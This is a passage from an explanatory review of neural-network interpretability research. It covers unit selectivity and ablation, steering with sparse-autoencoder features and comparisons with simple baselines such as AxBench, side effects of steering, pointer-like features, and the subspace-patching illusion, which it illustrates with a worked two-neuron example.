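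Redundancy may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, describes experiments in which Amjad and colleagues removed one unit at a time and then several together. Removing single units gave results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, but removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity helps.

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), in which they review this work, concludes that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes harms them. Reducing it also made networks more robust to natural corruptions of their input. This is good evidence that a network can classify well without selective units, but a network that has learned such units may still use them.

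Class selectivity also differs from selectivity for a concept. A unit that detects snow may respond to ski resorts, glaciers and mountain villages, so it would score low on class selectivity even if it detected snow perfectly.

### Removing units in groups

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed sets of units from a network that classifies scenes. The units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts included detectors of snow and mountains. Removing the 20 most important of a layer's 512 units reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes almost to chance. Removing the other 492 reduced it by only a few percentage points.

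They also changed units in networks that generate images. When they switched off units that matched trees in a generator of church scenes, the trees disappeared and the generator filled in the buildings behind them. Switching on door units added doors to buildings but usually not to the sky, which shows that a unit's effect depends on its context. These results are more informative than a fall in accuracy because we can compare the change in the picture with the unit's label.

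These results show that some groups of recognisable units clearly matter to what the network does, and for the classes or objects one would expect. This answers the strongest doubt raised by the 2018 experiments, that such units might be irrelevant. But the results don't support the idea of one neuron per concept. The experimenters had to remove groups of units to get large effects, and "ski resort" depended on units that detect several other things.

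### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment, reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), used a dictionary feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic fixed the feature's activation at ten times the highest value they had observed. The model then answered that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

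Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out this kind of intervention. An experimenter encodes the activation vector x with the SAE, changes one feature's activation from z to α, decodes the result and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. With a linear decoder, everything else cancels, which leaves

x_new = x + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's decoder direction. Steering therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and the encoder only determines how much.

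The demonstration showed that a feature's activating examples can correctly predict what the model will talk about when someone raises the feature. But at ten times the feature's maximum activation, the model was far outside its usual range, so this doesn't show that the feature plays the same role when the model answers an ordinary question about San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues also didn't compare raising the feature with simpler ways of getting a model to talk about a bridge.

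### Comparing SAEs with simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in the larger Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from machine-written labels of SAE features. For detection, they measured how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean:

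score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of zero makes the score zero. A response that repeats "bridge" endlessly therefore scores zero, as does a good answer that never mentions the bridge.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
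| SAE feature with the given label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it. Both methods beat the SAE features on both tests.

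The table also shows that how well a method detects a concept is a poor predictor of how well it steers. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. Using labelled texts to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

Prompting's high score is weaker evidence about whether features are real. The model's developers trained it to follow instructions, so asking for a concept works well, but this doesn't show which internal component stands for that concept. The poor SAE scores are also partly due to the labels, since a feature with the wrong label may steer badly towards it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

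### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suspected that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong features. They projected each feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary, listed the 20 highest-ranked tokens, and used that list to give the feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on the list. The output score measures whether raising the feature after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", makes a token on the list more likely.

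Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. For example, one early-layer feature fired on "primary" and had "primary" at the top of its list, but raising it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Its list contained forms of "hair", and raising it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Someone who saw only the activating texts would probably have judged the first feature to be the better match for its word.

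Selecting features with high output scores improved steering on AxBench. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the figures that Wu and colleagues had published. When they repeated the experiment without selection, they got higher scores than those figures, so the gain from selection itself was smaller. It raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. Each concept was paired with one feature, so discarding a feature also removed its concept from the average, while the other methods' scores still covered all the concepts, including the hard ones.

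Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their matching score penalised false alarms more than misses, by about ten to one for a tag found on 1% of posts. On AxBench, steering with these labels scored close to LoRA, a common way of retraining a model with less computing power, but below prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so these features' detection scores did predict their effects.

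This seems to contradict AxBench, where better detection didn't help steering. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matched pairs of features and tags and chose the steering strength separately for each pair, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards whatever concepts were on their list. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some features both detect and promote the concept they are named after, but not that an SAE has such a feature for every concept.

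When an SAE splits a feature into several, they may need to be selected together for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't the best set for steering it. Features whose directions resemble a probe's direction for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so a ranking by correlation can leave out useful ones.

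### Steering one concept and changing others

AxBench measures whether the intended concept appears, but not which other concepts change with it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues used generated sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

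Most features were informative about only one property, although each property was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own property, but would leave the others alone. They raised the best feature for each value, such as "past tense", to five times its maximum. A probe on the model's last layer then measured the change in every value, and they calculated

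selectivity = |change in the intended value| / sum of |changes in values of other properties|

Steering usually moved the intended value in the right direction, but average selectivity was only 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and how strongly the properties were correlated in the training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, spread over about eight other values, so each changes on average about half as much as the intended one. Raising a feature that reliably detects the past tense may therefore also change sentiment.

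When Mueller and colleagues raised two features together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features barely interfered with each other. Each feature's side effects come from what later layers do with its own direction. Showing that two features don't interact therefore isn't enough to show that each controls one concept.

The study used simple sentences, strong steering and only four properties, so the side effects may differ in size in ordinary use. The probe also measures information in the last layer, not the text the model would write. Even so, the features passed the detection test under favourable conditions, and passing didn't predict selective control.

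### Features that carry out functions

Some features may lack a stable effect because they help with an operation rather than stand for a concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish "value-like" features, tied to information such as which country a city is in, from "pointer-like" features, which support operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

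The researchers looked for pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B by selecting those active on at least 90% of a task's examples, across many different prompts and answers. They then removed all of a task's selected features at once. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and strength. The table shows results for a Top-K SAE, on examples the model originally answered correctly.

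| Task | Features removed | Accuracy | Accuracy in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated random sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Assigning made-up labels to words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing rules about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The selected features clearly mattered more than the controls. The effects were usually much smaller for a ReLU SAE, where removing the five copying features left accuracy at 95.7%. Removing features together doesn't show that each one is necessary.

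Hoang and colleagues then removed single features in many contexts and compared the changes in all the token scores. The changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. For value-like features they often stayed within a few directions, while for pointer-like features they were mostly scattered. Scattered changes make sense for a feature that helps with copying, because removing it should lower the score of whichever word is being copied, such as "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another. No list of promoted tokens would describe the feature, and adding its direction wouldn't steer the model towards any one concept, even though the model depends on it.

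A failed steering test is weak evidence that a feature is unimportant, because the feature may perform an operation rather than represent the concept the researcher expected. Hoang and colleagues found no overlap between the pointer-like and value-like features, but they selected the two groups by different procedures, so this doesn't show that the whole dictionary divides into these two types.

### The subspace-patching illusion

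A researcher can also copy a unit's value from another input instead of forcing it to an extreme. In subspace patching, the researcher runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, then replaces the base activation's component along one direction with the source's component. If the answer changes accordingly, the direction seems to carry the relevant information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this inference can be wrong.

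A layer with two neurons illustrates the problem. The first neuron's activation is 2 when the prompt has property C and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on later layers. The output is three times the second neuron's activation, but that activation is 0 on every normal prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of component disconnected and the second dormant.

Now patch along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), an equal mix of the two:

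1. The base prompt lacks C, so its activations are (0, 0). The source prompt has C, so its activations are (2, 0).
2. The difference between them is (2, 0), and its component along v is 1.41.
3. Patching adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the base activations.
4. The second neuron is now at 1, although it was 0 in both runs, and the output rises from 0 to 3.

| Intervention on the base prompt | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
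|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the first neuron | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the second neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch along v | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Patch both neurons completely | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C affects only the part of v that later layers ignore. Patching along v changes the output because it also moves the other part, so v appears to control the output by carrying C. A program that searches for the direction with the largest effect may well find such a mix. Makelov and colleagues also reported cases in real language models.

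Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also reject some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The effect is also real in one sense, because the patch does change the output through existing weights from the second neuron.

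Whether that counts as an illusion depends on the claim. In the example, changing v can change the output, but the model doesn't use v to respond to C, because on normal prompts C never reaches the output through this layer. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every direction with a disconnected part, but it doesn't show that the model uses v to respond to C.

### What a matched pair of tests adds

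The example also shows why the same unit has to pass both tests. The first neuron follows C perfectly but has no effect on the output, so it passes only the detection test. Raising the second neuron changes the output, so it passes the intervention test even though it carries no information about C.

The direction v, however, passes both, because its activation is higher when C is present and patching it changes the output. Ablation doesn't reveal the problem either. Removing v from the source activations leaves (1, −1), another state that never occurs, and the output falls to −3. The last row of the table does reveal the problem, because copying the whole vector between two normal prompts leaves the output unchanged. The effect of v must therefore come from the artificial combination. An intervention supports a claim about normal use only if it keeps the activations within combinations that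 normal inputs produce.

A matched pair can also show how a unit's mistakes affect the network's output. Measuring a "dog" unit's precision gives a researcher a list of the foxes and wolves on which it fires. The researcher can then lower the unit to its usual value for other animals, both on those pictures and on pictures of dogs. If the network's answer for the foxes changes from "dog" to "fox", later layers were using the unit's false alarms as evidence of a dog. If dogs become harder to recognise but nothing changes for the foxes, later layers were already discounting the false alarms, perhaps by combining the unit with others.
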